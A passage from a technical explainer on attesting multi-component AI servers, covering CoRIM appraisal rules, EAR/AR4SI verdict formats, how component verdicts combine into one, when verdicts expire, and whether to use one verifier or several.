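As recently as revision 10 of the format, multiple values in one statement could mean either parts of one state or alternative states. O'Donoghue (2026), an engineer at Qualcomm, objected on the working group's mailing list that giving one record two meanings would make implementations incompatible. Revision 12 requires a separate statement for each alternative state, except for shortcuts such as ranges.

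The draft is ambiguous about which claims the verifier corroborates when a reference value matches only part of a tuple. Suppose one tuple holds all 64 of a GPU's records, and the maker's reference value covers 60 of them. Under the processing rule, the verifier copies the matched tuple's whole list, which would put the maker's authority behind four records that the maker never described. Elsewhere, Birkholz and colleagues write that the verifier copies only the matched claims. Copying only those claims is safer, since an attacker might have changed one of the other four records.

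A **conditional endorsement** can depend on several parts. For example, a server builder could state that a certain GPU release and a certain switch release form a tested combination, and the claim would apply only when both are present. The endorser sets the condition, and the verifier's owner can't loosen it. Thaler and colleagues explain that the condition determines whether a claim applies to the machine and doesn't establish whether the machine is trustworthy.

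An endorsement's conditions can match evidence that no reference value has corroborated. A lab's certificate could therefore be added to the set even if the GPU's maker had withdrawn its approval of that firmware. For a plain endorsed value, the only condition is the part's identity, so a card with altered firmware would still receive the claim that its model keeps keys in hardware. That claim may well be true, but it doesn't make the firmware safe. The rules are not final, and an editors' comment in revision 12 suggests that it is wrong to match endorsements against reference values at all.

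To appraise a **key statement**, the verifier goes beyond comparing values. It checks that the key's certificate leads to a trusted authority and has not been revoked, or asks for proof that the device holds the private key. If a key statement applies and none of its keys passes, the entire appraisal fails, whereas a wrong firmware hash only means that phase 3 adds nothing. If all 23 parts of the example server shared one claims set, a revoked certificate on one network card could make the whole server's appraisal fail.

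The draft is also inconsistent about whose authority applies to a checked key. The definition of the statement gives joint authority to the endorser and the verifier, while the pseudocode lists only the verifier. A policy that checks a key for the GPU maker's authority might find it in one implementation but not in another.

### The server as a graph

Domain membership statements describe how a machine is put together. The members of one domain can be domains themselves, so a few statements can describe a whole server. For the example server with 23 attesters, the builder might sign three:

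- The server consists of a CPU board, a GPU board, eight network cards and a BMC.
- The CPU board consists of two CPUs.
- The GPU board consists of eight GPUs and four switches.

The domains and their members form a graph with the server at the top; the two boards, the cards and the BMC below it; and the processors and switches at the bottom. No domain may contain itself, directly or through other domains.

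The verifier accepts a membership statement only when the claims set contains every member, either as evidence or as a domain it has already accepted. On the first pass it accepts the two boards, but it can't accept the server because neither board was in the set when the pass began. It accepts the server on the second pass. If the fifth GPU is missing, the verifier can't accept the GPU board, so it can't accept the server either. A policy that requires the server's entry will then reject the machine.

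This is a form of the signed list of expected parts that Sun and colleagues' composite token needs but does not define. It has some weaknesses as a list, which follow from the matching rules:

- The builder has to identify each GPU individually. A description that gives only the model would match any GPU of that model, so one GPU could stand in for all eight.
- The statement doesn't forbid extra parts. If *L* is the set of listed parts and *N* the set of reported ones, the verifier checks that *L* is contained in *N*, not that the two are equal. A ninth network card could send evidence without preventing a match, so the policy has to look for extra parts itself.
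- A part counts as present if its evidence is in the set, even if its firmware matches no reference value.

An index number identifies a GPU less reliably than the GPU's key does, because an untrusted collector could assign the wrong number. But if the builder uses keys, it needs a separate statement for every server.

### When trust in one part waits on another

A trust dependency is a second kind of link in the graph. It connects a part to its trustees, which the verifier must find trustworthy before it can finish judging the part that depends on them. For example, an operating system depends on the program that loaded it, and a peripheral device may depend on the controller of its bus.

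Birkholz and colleagues list several reasons for such a link. The trustee may collect or sign evidence about the other part, load its firmware, or supply its secrets. It may also run security-relevant code for the other part or be embedded in it. In the example server, the BMC would depend on the root-of-trust chip that measures it. A GPU in confidential mode would depend on the CPU, because the GPU's driver runs in a virtual machine that the CPU protects.

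Dependencies must not form a loop. If the GPU depended on the CPU and the CPU depended on the GPU, the verifier could never finish judging either. It therefore checks for loops before it begins and leaves out any set of dependencies that contains one.

Phases 2 to 4 establish only that a dependency exists. Adding it to the claims set doesn't enforce it, so the policy later has to check that each trustee has corroborated evidence. If the relying party makes part of that decision, the attestation result may need to include the dependencies too.

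The pseudocode for accepting a dependency also has errors. In the prose, both parts only need to belong to the membership graph. In the pseudocode, the verifier looks for the CPU among the GPU's own members, so it would not find the CPU and would reject the example above. Another error makes the check succeed for a part that has members of its own, even if none of them is the trustee. The pseudocode is meant to help readers rather than to be run, but a verifier copied from it would reject valid dependencies and accept invalid ones.

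### A worked appraisal

The draft's example concerns a single device from a fictitious company, Acme. The manufacturer approves two firmware hashes, and a certifier endorses devices that have the first. The device reports the first hash. The verifier adds this evidence to its set, then a copy of it under the manufacturer's authority, and then the certificate. The second approved hash doesn't match the evidence, so the verifier adds nothing for it.

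A composite machine needs a longer example. Suppose a small server has one CPU, one GPU and one network card, and the devices report these made-up hashes:

| Part | Reported firmware | Approved firmware |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, model C, unit 11 | 3f8a | 51e0 |
| GPU, model G, unit 22 | 7b21 | 7b21 and 88c3, in separate statements |
| Network card, model N, unit 33 | d94c | None published |

The verifier also has the endorsed value, the conditional endorsement, the membership statement and the trust dependency from the earlier table. The example omits key statements for brevity. Since nothing is removed from the claims set, one table can show it after every phase. The set has three entries after phase 2, four after phase 3 and eight after phase 4.

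| Entry | Added in phase | Environment | Claim | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | CPU, model C, unit 11 | Firmware 3f8a | The CPU's key |
| 2 | 2 | GPU, model G, unit 22 | Firmware 7b21 | The GPU's key |
| 3 | 2 | Card, model N, unit 33 | Firmware d94c | The card's key |
| 4 | 3 | GPU, model G | Firmware 7b21 | GPU maker |
| 5 | 4 | GPU, model G | Certificate 17 | Testing lab |
| 6 | 4 | Card, model N | Signing key kept in hardware | Card maker |
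| 7 | 4 | Server | Consists of units 11, 22 and 33 | Server builder |
| 8 | 4 | GPU, unit 22 | Depends on unit 11 | Server builder |

In phase 1, the verifier checks three device signatures and the signatures on the suppliers' files, and translates everything into tuples. In phase 2, it adds the three hashes as the devices reported them. At this point the verifier cannot tell an altered device from a sound one.

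In Phase 3, the verifier makes three comparisons. The CPU maker's statement is for the right model, but the values 51e0 and 3f8a don't match, so the verifier adds nothing. The GPU maker's first statement matches and produces entry 4. Its second statement doesn't match, which isn't a problem because a GPU can run only one release at a time. The verifier has nothing to compare for the card.

In phase 4, the lab's condition holds because the GPU has firmware 7b21, and the card maker's endorsement applies because the card is a model N. The verifier finds evidence from all three members and accepts the server as a domain. It then accepts the dependency, following the rule in the prose.

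A policy might require that every part have its maker's approval and that the parts it relies on be accepted first. The CPU and the card both fail this policy. The GPU has its maker's approval and a certificate, but it fails too, because its driver runs under the protection of a CPU whose firmware nobody has approved.

Entry 4 gives the GPU's model but not its unit number, following the draft's own example, in which the corroborated entry omits the device's individual identifier. This makes no difference with one GPU. But suppose a server has eight GPUs of model G, and one is running altered firmware. The seven sound GPUs would all produce the same entry, and the verifier removes duplicates, so a policy can't count corroborated entries to find out how many GPUs are sound. For each GPU, it has to look for an approved entry with the same hash as that GPU's own evidence.

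### No match and no reference value

At the end of the example, the CPU and the network card have entries under their own keys, but neither has a supplier's approval for its firmware. The CPU lacks approval because it reported a different hash from the one its maker published for this model. Nobody has published a hash for the card, so the verifier could not assess its firmware.

A mismatch points to a problem with the part, so an operator would inspect the server. Someone may have altered the firmware, or the operator may have installed a release that the maker has not yet added to its file. If the reference value is missing, the operator would look for a file instead, because the gap points to a problem with the verifier's records. The maker may publish no values, its file may be out of date or use an unknown profile, or the file may identify the model differently from the evidence.

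The claims set doesn't preserve this distinction, because a failed comparison leaves no entry. To report it, a verifier has to keep its own count. For each part, let *n* be the number of reference values that describe it, and *m* the number of those that match its evidence.

| | *n* | *m* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 2 | 1 | A supplier approves the firmware |
| CPU | 1 | 0 | The firmware matches no approved value |
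| Network card | 0 | 0 | No reference value found |

Many older devices have no reference values, but an owner who wants to tolerate such parts should list them by name instead of tolerating every part with *n* = 0. An attacker could exploit the broader policy, even if mismatches are rejected, by altering the CPU's firmware and keeping the maker's file from reaching the verifier. This would reduce *n* from 1 to 0, so the CPU would be tolerated instead of rejected. Thaler and colleagues warn of a similar attack on endorsements, in which a party that relays them supplies an old one and holds back its replacement.

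### When two suppliers describe the same part

Suppose the server's builder modifies the network card's firmware. The card maker publishes the hash d900 for this model, and the builder publishes d94c. The card reports d94c, so the verifier adds an approved entry under the builder's authority and none under the maker's. The card passes a policy that accepts either company's authority but fails one that requires the maker's.

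If the verifier merged the two lists without recording who wrote each one, it could determine only that someone had approved d94c. Any supplier it trusted for one part could then approve firmware for every other part. An attacker who stole the signing key of a company that makes fan controllers could publish a reference value for altered GPU firmware, and a GPU running that firmware would pass.

Thaler and colleagues therefore reject a single list of trusted endorsers. An operating system's vendor may be a good authority on that system but not on the hardware beneath it. The appraisal policy has to state which supplier may vouch for which part. The evidence can help the verifier find a supplier's files, but it must not give the supplier any authority, because an altered device could then name its own endorsers.

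Even a single component may need more than one authority. NVIDIA is the natural authority for two of the ConnectX-8's four settings hashes, and the company that built the product is the natural authority for the other two. CoRIM can express this because each company can sign a statement that covers only its own measurements.

Two companies can also sign the same manifest. In the message that raised the problem of alternative states, O'Donoghue asked for manifests that a chip vendor and a device maker could both sign. He later added the case of one manufacturer whose customers need different signature algorithms, some for regulatory reasons. Revision 12 allows both. The verifier must check the signature of the company that created the manifest. It checks the other signatures only if its policy requires them, so a second signature adds no protection for an owner whose policy doesn't mention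 it.

Two statements from the same supplier can contradict each other, and recording the authority behind each one doesn't resolve the contradiction. A supplier might endorse firmware with a certain hash as trusted in March, then as untrusted in June after someone finds a flaw. Both endorsements would have valid signatures from a supplier in good standing. The verifier has to know which one is current, and Thaler and colleagues point out that an expiry date isn't enough, because the March endorsement may not have expired.

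### What the verifier's owner decides

The reference verifier ends with a set of claims, not a verdict. Birkholz and colleagues leave the later phases out of scope and leave several decisions to the owner:

- whose root certificates the verifier trusts, and which supplier may vouch for which part;
- whether a supplier's file takes effect at once or only after a separate list activates it;
- whether a part needs a supplier's approval, and what happens to parts without one;
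- whether the server must match a membership statement, and how strictly to apply dependencies.

The policy can add conclusions to the claims set. In a June 2026 working copy of the draft, Birkholz and colleagues gave the example of a policy that records "TRUSTED=TRUE" for a subsystem if all its components are correctly configured. The new claim has the authority of the verifier's owner, so it stays separate from manufacturers' claims.

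The owner also decides how much of this detail to implement, with little official advice. Fioccola (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, recommended that the draft include a section on how operators would deploy and manage CoRIM, including its compatibility with older versions. Revision 12 has no such section. The gap matters because the editors are still settling the matching rules. The section on comparisons contains a note to check, for each kind of statement, whether the verifier should compare authorities at all. A supplier can already write a condition that applies only to claims with a particular authority, but the pseudocode for conditional endorsements drops that restriction during translation. Until the editors fix this, a lab that certifies a GPU only when its maker has approved the firmware can't be sure that every verifier will enforce the requirement for the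 maker's approval.

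## How do many component verdicts become one judgment?

After the comparison with reference values, the verifier has a set of claims, but the company renting the example server needs an answer that its key service can act on. The verifier's policy has to turn the claims into a verdict on each of the 23 parts, and then combine those verdicts into one.

Two drafts from the IETF's attestation working group define how a verifier expresses the outcome. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines EAR, a format for the signed attestation result. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), usually called AR4SI, defines the scale of verdicts that EAR uses. Neither draft is final, and the May 2026 revision of AR4SI still has placeholder text where its security section should be.

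### What the result contains

An EAR is an Entity Attestation Token with one submodule for each attester that the verifier appraised. At the top level, it has the time of issue and the verifier's name and software build. It can also have an overall status, an expiry time, a nonce, the original evidence and a map of how the attesters are arranged.

Each submodule has its own status and normally a trustworthiness vector, which breaks the status down by category. The verifier may leave out the vector only if the party requesting the appraisal asks it to, and Fossati and colleagues advise against asking. A submodule can also list the policies the verifier applied. It keeps claims copied from the evidence separate from claims the verifier added.

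The top-level nonce shows that the result is fresh, while a nonce inside a submodule comes from the evidence and shows that the evidence is fresh. A relying party that checked only the top-level nonce could accept a new verdict on old evidence.

The vector has up to eight categories, and the verifier gives each one a whole number from −128 to 127. These are the main values that AR4SI defines:

| Category | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
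|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identity | 2: known device, not known to be compromised | None specific | 96: known but untrustworthy device; 97: unknown device that should be known |
| Configuration | 2: approved; 3: no known vulnerabilities | 32: known vulnerabilities; 36: relevant settings unavailable | 96: unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| Executables | 2: only approved code during and after boot; 3: only approved code during boot | 32: genuine code with known flaws; 33: unrecognised code | 96: code known to be unacceptable |
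| File system | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: unacceptable files |
| Hardware, including firmware | 2: genuine and supported | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised when it should be known |
| Runtime opaque (who can read memory) | 2: encrypted against the host | 32: isolated from other guests but not encrypted against the host | 96: unacceptably visible |
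| Storage opaque (how the device stores secrets) | 2: encrypted with keys held in hardware | 32: encrypted with other keys | 96: unencrypted |
| Sourced data (where input comes from) | 2: attested sources in good standing | 32: unattested sources, or sources with warnings | 96: untrustworthy sources |

The numbers fall into four tiers. Numbers below −1 are for reasons the standard doesn't define. A relying party that doesn't recognise a number can act on its tier instead.

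| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | | The verifier makes no claim |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier supports this aspect of the device |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers the device untrustworthy in this respect |

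In the first tier, 0 means the evidence was insufficient, 1 means it contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and −1 means the verifier malfunctioned.

The verifier has to compress a lot of evidence into each number. An H100's 64 measurement records might all fall into two or three categories. To choose a number, the verifier looks first for a contraindicated value that applies, then for a warning, then for an affirming value, and uses 0 or −1 only if it finds none of these. An affirming value therefore overrides missing information, but not a warning or a contraindicated value. Voit and colleagues leave the value 1 out of this procedure, although they define it for cases such as a composite machine that a verifier only partly understands.

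### The worst part sets the limit

A part's status may be no better than the worst value in its vector, and the server's overall status may be no better than that of its worst part. In EAR the tiers have the numbers 0 (none), 2 (affirming), 32 (warning) and 96 (contraindicated). If *s*₁ to *s*₂₃ are the statuses of the parts and none of them is 0, the overall status *S* must satisfy

*S* ≥ max(*s*₁, …, *s*₂₃)

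One contraindicated network card therefore makes the whole server contraindicated, even if the other 22 parts are affirming. The verifier may choose a worse overall status than the formula requires, but not a better one.

The drafts don't make clear whether "none" is better or worse than "affirming". Veraison's *ear 0.5.0*, a software library for EAR, starts each part at "none" and raises the status to the highest tier number in the vector, so a category without a claim never makes the status worse. One example in the EAR draft fits the opposite ranking, since its status is "none" beside four affirming values.

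The difference matters for the small server in the worked appraisal, whose GPU matched a reference value but whose network card had no reference value. Suppose the operator has since repaired the CPU, so the CPU and GPU are both "affirming" and the card's status is "none". If the verifier ranked the parts as Veraison's library ranks categories, the server would be "affirming" even though nobody had checked the card's firmware. The server could not be "affirming" if the verifier treated "none" as the worse status. A relying party can avoid the ambiguity by requiring an explicit "affirming" from every part it cares about.

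A part can also have the status "affirming" when some of its values are missing. Fossati and colleagues give an example with two attesters, an Arm platform and the confidential workload running on it. The workload's status is "affirming" even though its vector has only an affirming identity. The other values are missing because the verifier may have no reference values for the workload's code. Fossati and colleagues leave it to the relying party to complete the appraisal.

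The optional topology claim lists the attesters beneath each attester. For the example server, the lead attester's entry could list the two CPUs, eight GPUs, four switches and eight network cards. This helps a relying party tell, for example, whether a bad verdict belongs to a card's small BMC or the server's main one. Every name in the claim must be the label of an appraised attester, so a GPU board with no signing key of its own may be a domain in a CoRIM manifest but not appear in the claim. A GPU that the collector left out would also be missing, so the relying party still needs the signed list of expected parts. The claim also doesn't change the status rule, which treats a bad part the same way wherever it sits in the topology.

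### What the rule costs

Suppose that each of the 23 parts passes 99% of the time, an illustrative figure, and that failures are independent. The chance that all of them pass is

0.99²³ ≈ 0.794

so about 79% of servers pass. In a fleet of 1,000, about 230 of the 23,000 parts would fail in each round of checks, and these failures would spoil the verdicts on about 206 servers. For 99% of servers to pass, each part would have to fail only about once in 2,300 checks. If the network cards were BlueFields with their own BMCs, the server would have 31 attesters and the pass rate would fall to 73%.

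Failures in a real server are often not independent. The eight GPUs normally run the same firmware, so if the maker has not published a reference value for that release, all eight fail together. In the table, every part has a 99% pass rate and only the pattern of failures varies.

| Pattern of failures | Servers that pass |
|---|---|
| No server ever has two failed parts at once | 77% |
| All 23 parts fail independently | 79% |
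| Half the risk is independent, and half is shared by parts of the same type | 87% |
| All parts of the same type pass or fail together | 95% |
| All 23 parts pass or fail together | 99% |

The 95% figure is 0.99⁵, because the server has five types of part. The first and last rows are the limits, since the chance of at least one failure must be between 1% and 23% (23 × 1%), whatever the pattern.

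Shared causes therefore raise the average pass rate, but they usually affect more than one server. If all 1,000 servers run the same GPU release and its maker withdraws the reference value, all 1,000 fail at once. With independent failures, the operator would lose about 206 servers in each round and very rarely more than 250. If every failure instead came from a cause affecting one type of part across the whole fleet, 95% of rounds would have no failures, and every server would fail in the other 5%. An operator can plan spare capacity for independent failures, but not easily for the loss of the whole fleet.

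Frequent failures also make real attacks harder to notice. If an attacker altered one server in a fleet of 10,000, about 2,060 others would fail in the same round for ordinary reasons. An operator who saw only the overall status could not tell which server had been altered.

### All-or-nothing and graded verdicts

A tenant deciding whether to release the key to a model's weights has good reason to want an all-or-nothing verdict. If one of the eight GPUs runs altered firmware, an attacker may be able to copy whatever weights it holds, even if the other seven are sound, and the tenant can't undo the leak. Refusing a healthy server does much less harm, because the tenant can ask for another one. With a 79% pass rate and other servers available, a tenant would need to try about 1.3 servers on average.

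A simple rule is also easier to write correctly, but it can still have a gap. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* includes a sample policy that passes only if every result comes from a GPU and has matching measurements. The policy doesn't count the results, so a server that should have eight GPUs would pass with seven.

An operator scheduling repairs needs more detail. Suppose one server has a storage network card with a known vulnerability (hardware 32) and another has a GPU with unrecognised firmware (hardware 97). The operator might update the card at the next maintenance period but take the second server out of service at once. A bare "fail" for both would lead to either unnecessary downtime or a dangerous delay. Fossati and colleagues allow for repairs with an extension to TEEP, a protocol for managing software in protected environments. The extension gives the managing service the hardware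 model, version and software manifests it needs to decide what to install.

A relying party can also grade its response to a server. Voit and colleagues mention limiting the rate of a connection, or connecting the server only to a particular protected environment. They suggest a decision rule between the two approaches, which accepts the server if every mandatory category is affirming and no disqualifying category is contraindicated. A warning in a non-mandatory category would not block the server.

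The objection to graded verdicts is that attackers can aim for whatever the policy tolerates. If a policy accepts network cards with known vulnerabilities, an attacker can install a genuine old firmware release and exploit it without having to alter the firmware. Whether that matters depends on what the card can reach. If the guest encrypts everything before it leaves the protected environment, a compromised card can delay or drop the traffic but not read it. A tenant could then be strict about the CPU and GPUs and tolerant about the card. The same tolerance would be a mistake if the card could read unencrypted weights in memory.

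The strictness can also vary with the secret. Confidential Containers' *Policies*, documentation for an open-source project that runs containers in protected environments, shows how a key service can apply different rules to different secrets. Its sample rules also show how easily a policy can be too loose:

- The default rule releases secrets to any request whose evidence comes from something other than the project's test attester, without requiring a good status.
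- The stricter samples require "affirming" from the CPU and don't mention a GPU, so a GPU's bad verdict would not stop the release.
- One sample requires the value 2 for executables and explains that it covers code loaded during boot. In the May 2026 revision of AR4SI, 2 also covers code loaded after boot, and 3 has the narrower meaning.

A tenant who copied the last rule would have to find out which definition the verifier used before relying on the number.

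### A profile for CPUs with confidential GPUs

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) adapts EAR to confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the proposal, which the IETF's working group has not adopted. Under its explicit all-or-nothing rule, the relying party should release a secret only if every component in the result is trusted and bound to the others. The result also includes a temporary public key, so the relying party can encrypt the secret for that virtual machine alone.

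Two assumptions limit where the profile applies. The first is that the set of parts stays fixed after the provider sets up the virtual machine. If someone attaches another GPU later, the result no longer describes the machine, so the platform has to block such changes.

The second is that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with each other, for example over NVLink, the connection between NVIDIA GPUs. That suits a guest with one GPU, or with several GPUs that each run a separate model, but not the usual way of running a large model on the example server, which spreads the model over eight GPUs and sends intermediate results through the four switches. The profile has no section for those switches, the network cards or the BMC. "All-or-nothing" therefore covers only the CPU platform, the guest and its GPUs, not all 23 parts.

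The profile adds two useful claims. The first, ear_all_submods_bound, records whether the components in the result are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". It doesn't identify the method of binding, so a relying party has to learn from the verifier's documentation whether the method prevents relay. Like the topology claim, it covers only the components in the result. The values are text, and many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so a careless program could accept the components as provably bound even when the value is "false".

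The purpose claim, ear_nvidia_purpose, records the context in which the GPU produced its evidence. A GPU can produce evidence for an operator's inventory check through a management channel, or for a guest that is about to send it confidential data. Both checks could result in an affirming verdict on the same firmware, but only the second concerns the protected connection between the guest and the GPU. A tenant's key service should therefore reject a result made for inventory.

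### The sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a complete sample result with three components: the CPU platform, the guest and one GPU. All three are "affirming", the overall status is "affirming", and the binding claim is "true". But the detailed results give reasons to doubt each component.

The verifier's claims list the CPU platform's status as "OutOfDate" because of two Intel security advisories. However, the vector gives the hardware a value of 2, which means genuine and supported. AR4SI uses 32, a warning value, for genuine hardware and firmware with known vulnerabilities. A verifier must check for warning values before affirming ones, so 32 appears to be correct. With that value, neither the platform nor the whole machine could be rated better than "warning".

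The sample's policy, "tdx-default-v1", may explain why the result is "affirming" despite the two advisories. Intel explains in its verification service documentation that default policies generally check only whether the verifier can authenticate the quote, and that establishing trustworthiness takes a further appraisal policy. If the sample reflects such a default, "affirming" means little more than that the quote is authentic. A less likely explanation is that the advisories might not affect this workload. That may be a good reason for a relying party to accept a warning, but AR4SI's definition of 32 makes no exception for vulnerabilities that seem irrelevant.

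The profile sorts the parts of the GPU's evidence into three lists: those that match reference values, those that conflict with them, and those for which the verifier found none. This preserves the distinction between a mismatch and a missing reference value, which a CoRIM claims set loses. In the sample, nothing conflicts, but the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for a set of firmware microcode. The vector still gives 2 for configuration, executables and hardware.

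AR4SI offers three candidates for the unmatched microcode, and they fall into three different tiers:

| Reading of the missing reference value | Value | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier can't evaluate this part of the evidence | 1, in any category | None |
| The GPU has loaded code that the verifier doesn't recognise | Executables 33 | Warning |
| The verifier should recognise this firmware but doesn't | Hardware 97 | Contraindicated |

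The right choice depends on whether the verifier ought to have had the value, which the token doesn't show. An affirming verdict might still be justified, because the sample also records that firmware measurements in the GPU's certificate chain match their reference values, and those measurements might cover the same microcode. But a relying party can't confirm from the token that they do. Without that confirmation, the value 2 for executables is hard to defend, because it means the GPU has loaded only approved code.

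For the guest, the sample sets tpm_signingdisabled to "true", which the profile defines as no code-signing enforcement, so unsigned programs can load. It lists TPM registers 0 to 7, which by convention cover firmware and early boot. Yet the executables value is again 2, which stands for approved code during and after boot. The strongest value the verifier could support on this evidence would be 3, which covers only the boot process.

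The token is an illustration, not a record from a working machine, and its contents are partly inconsistent. Its issue time is in October 2022 and matches one in the EAR draft's own example, but its validity period starts in December 2025. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, the chip in the H100, but the measurements belong to a GB100, from the next generation. The sample shows that a result can follow the format and satisfy the worst-component rule even when the overall status doesn't reflect known problems, but because it is only an illustration, it isn't evidence that Azure issues misleading verdicts. The rule only combines the numbers it is given, so a verifier that gives each component too good a number will also give the server too good a status.

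### What to read besides the headline

A key service that guards model weights can protect itself by testing the fields beneath the overall status. Applied to the sample, the checks would look like this:

| What to read | In the sample | A strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and policy identifiers | A default policy for the CPU platform | Accept only policies whose rules the tenant knows |
| Number and identity of components | One GPU | Match the signed list of expected parts |
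| Each vector, category by category | No file-system or memory-visibility values | Require a value for every category that matters |
| Platform status and advisories | "OutOfDate", two advisories | Refuse, or list the advisories the tenant accepts |
| Unmatched and conflicting measurements | Two unmatched, none conflicting | Refuse unless the tenant has approved the exception |
| Binding and purpose | "true"; a guest using a bounce buffer | Require the exact expected text |
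| Nonces and times | A nonce for the GPU's evidence, none shown for the platform's | Check that both pieces of evidence are fresh |

A missing category is not always a fault, because Voit and colleagues treat some properties as implicit for some types of attester. For example, a genuine TDX quote already implies that the host can't read the guest's memory, so the verifier may leave that value out. They also warn that an affirming hardware value for a confidential virtual machine may cover only the protected environment, not the rest of the server. The relying party therefore has to know the type of attester before it can interpret a missing category.

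The tenant should also write these rules so that the key service requires good values instead of looking for bad ones, because the drafts are changing quickly. In the May revision of their profile, Kostal and colleagues named the kernel debugging claim azurevm_kerneldebug_enabled. In July they changed the first part of the name to "tpm". A rule that refused any guest whose old claim was "true" would not find that claim in a July token, so it would admit a guest with debugging enabled. A rule that required the old claim to be "false" would reject every July token, which is inconvenient but safe.

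These checks remove some of the simplicity the overall status was meant to provide. A tenant can limit the work by asking the verifier to apply a stricter policy, so that an outdated platform produces a warning. The tenant then has to read the details only when choosing or auditing the verifier, rather than at every key release.

### When a verdict should end

EAR requires an issue time but makes the expiry time optional, so a relying party may have to set its own limit. The sample token is valid for eight hours.

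A composite verdict goes out of date faster than a verdict on one part. Suppose that each part restarts, receives an update or leaves the server once every 30 days on average, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one event within eight hours is about 1% for a single part. For all 23 parts it is

1 − e^(−23 × 8/720) ≈ 0.23

where 720 is the number of hours in 30 days. Almost a quarter of eight-hour verdicts would then be out of date before they expired. Operators often restart or update many parts together, which would lower the figure, but expiry alone would still miss many changes.

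Certain events should therefore end a verdict early. Voit and colleagues give software updates, changes to the attester's secrets, and hard resets as reasons to collect new evidence. If trust depends on a continuous connection, they recommend clearing all earlier claims when a restart breaks it. For the example server, the events call for different responses:

| Event | Why the old verdict is no longer enough | Response |
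|---|---|---|
| A part resets | It may have started different firmware | Collect new evidence |
| Someone updates firmware or settings | The measurements have changed | Collect new evidence, with reference values for the new release |
| Someone replaces or adds a part | The verdict describes a different set of devices | Update the signed list and attest the whole server again |
| A manufacturer withdraws a reference value or revokes a certificate | The server is the same, but the judgment of it has changed | Appraise the existing evidence again |

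After a reset, the verifier could request new evidence from only the affected part and keep the other 22 verdicts. This would save work for an operator's inventory, but it is less suitable for a tenant because the combined result would mix evidence from different times and could no longer show that all the parts were in a good state at the same time. The Azure profile requires full re-attestation after a change.

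For the last event in the table, the verifier doesn't need to contact the server if the EAR includes the original evidence, but Fossati and colleagues want issuers to be able to omit it for privacy reasons. They also don't define a way to recall a result before it expires, so a relying party would first have to learn that something had changed.

Voit and colleagues describe a way to check a stored result without repeating the full appraisal. The relying party sends the server a nonce. The server's attesting environment signs the nonce together with the verifier's signature on the stored result, and can add new evidence. The relying party checks both signatures and works out how much time has passed since the original appraisal. If that time is too long or uncertain, it treats the trustworthiness vector as empty.

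A new signature proves that the attester named in the result is still present and still holds its key. But in a composite server, the signature may come from the lead attester alone. If someone has replaced a GPU since the appraisal, the lead attester's new signature would still be valid, and the result would still include the verdict on the GPU that was removed. The new evidence therefore has to cover every component that could have changed.

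The relying party also cannot count on hearing about a change. It may notice a broken connection, but an attacker who swaps a GPU will not report it. A short expiry time limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, but it requires more frequent appraisals, which give a healthy server more chances to fail one.

Ending a verdict also can't undo what the relying party did while it was valid. A guest that has already decrypted the weights can keep using them after the result expires. A tenant who sends new data throughout a job can stop sending it when re-attestation fails, and a tenant who encrypts the weights in sections can withhold the remaining keys. A tenant who releases one key for the whole model at the start can't withhold the weights later, so the first appraisal has to be strict.

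## Should one verifier appraise the whole server, or several?

A tenant who wants a strict first appraisal also has to choose who performs it. One verifier could appraise all 23 parts of the example server, or several could each appraise the parts they are best equipped to check and then combine their verdicts.

### Why one verifier may not be enough

To appraise a part, a verifier needs software that can read the part's evidence, plus reference values, endorsements and a policy. The example server would send it CPU quotes, TPM quotes, GPU reports and SPDM measurements, each in the manufacturer's own numbering. Cloud providers add their own wrappers. Azure, for instance, puts evidence from a virtual TPM on top of the CPU's hardware report. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) observes that the open-source verifier Trustee therefore treats Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as four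 platforms instead of two. The work thus grows with the number of combinations of chip and wrapper.

In the draft on multiple verifiers, which the IETF's attestation working group has adopted, Deshpande and colleagues add commercial reasons for using several verifiers. An operator may install thousands of new accelerators, and the verifier's owner then needs code and reference values for a part it has never handled. Some suppliers also want to keep their reference values or policies secret. A supplier that runs its own verifier can return a verdict without disclosing them.

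That secrecy is only partial, because anyone who sees both the evidence and the verdict learns whether the supplier approves the submitted hash. The supplier can still hide hashes that nobody has submitted, such as those of unreleased firmware.

Using several verifiers can also limit the damage from a security bug. A verifier reads input that an attacker may have written, and Trustee runs its 11 built-in backends inside the verifier's process. A bug in the code for one platform could let an attacker falsify verdicts on all the others. If a separate verifier handled only network cards, a bug in its code would put only the network cards' verdicts at risk.

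### What a single verifier does better

A tenant who relies on one verifier only has to examine one operator, one policy and one signing key. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that coordination among several verifiers can give attackers more to attack. Relying on several verifiers also makes interruptions more likely. If each verifier works 99.9% of the time and outages are independent, a tenant who needs one goes without verdicts for about 9 hours a year, compared with about 35 hours for a tenant who needs all four of four verifiers.

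A single verifier also has all the claims, so it can apply rules that span several parts, such as a tested combination of GPU and switch firmware or a GPU's dependence on the CPU. If separate verifiers appraise these parts, whoever combines their verdicts can apply such rules only if the verdicts include the parts' versions and identities, not just a "pass".

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose Intel's verifier appraises the two CPUs in the example server, NVIDIA's appraises the GPUs, switches and network cards, and the server builder's appraises the BMC. Deshpande and colleagues describe three patterns for connecting these component verifiers.

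In the **hierarchical pattern**, a lead verifier stands between the component verifiers and everyone else. Here the tenant runs it.

1. The tenant's key service forwards the server's composite evidence to the lead verifier, which checks the nonce and any signature on the whole package.
2. The lead verifier splits the package and sends each component verifier its share.
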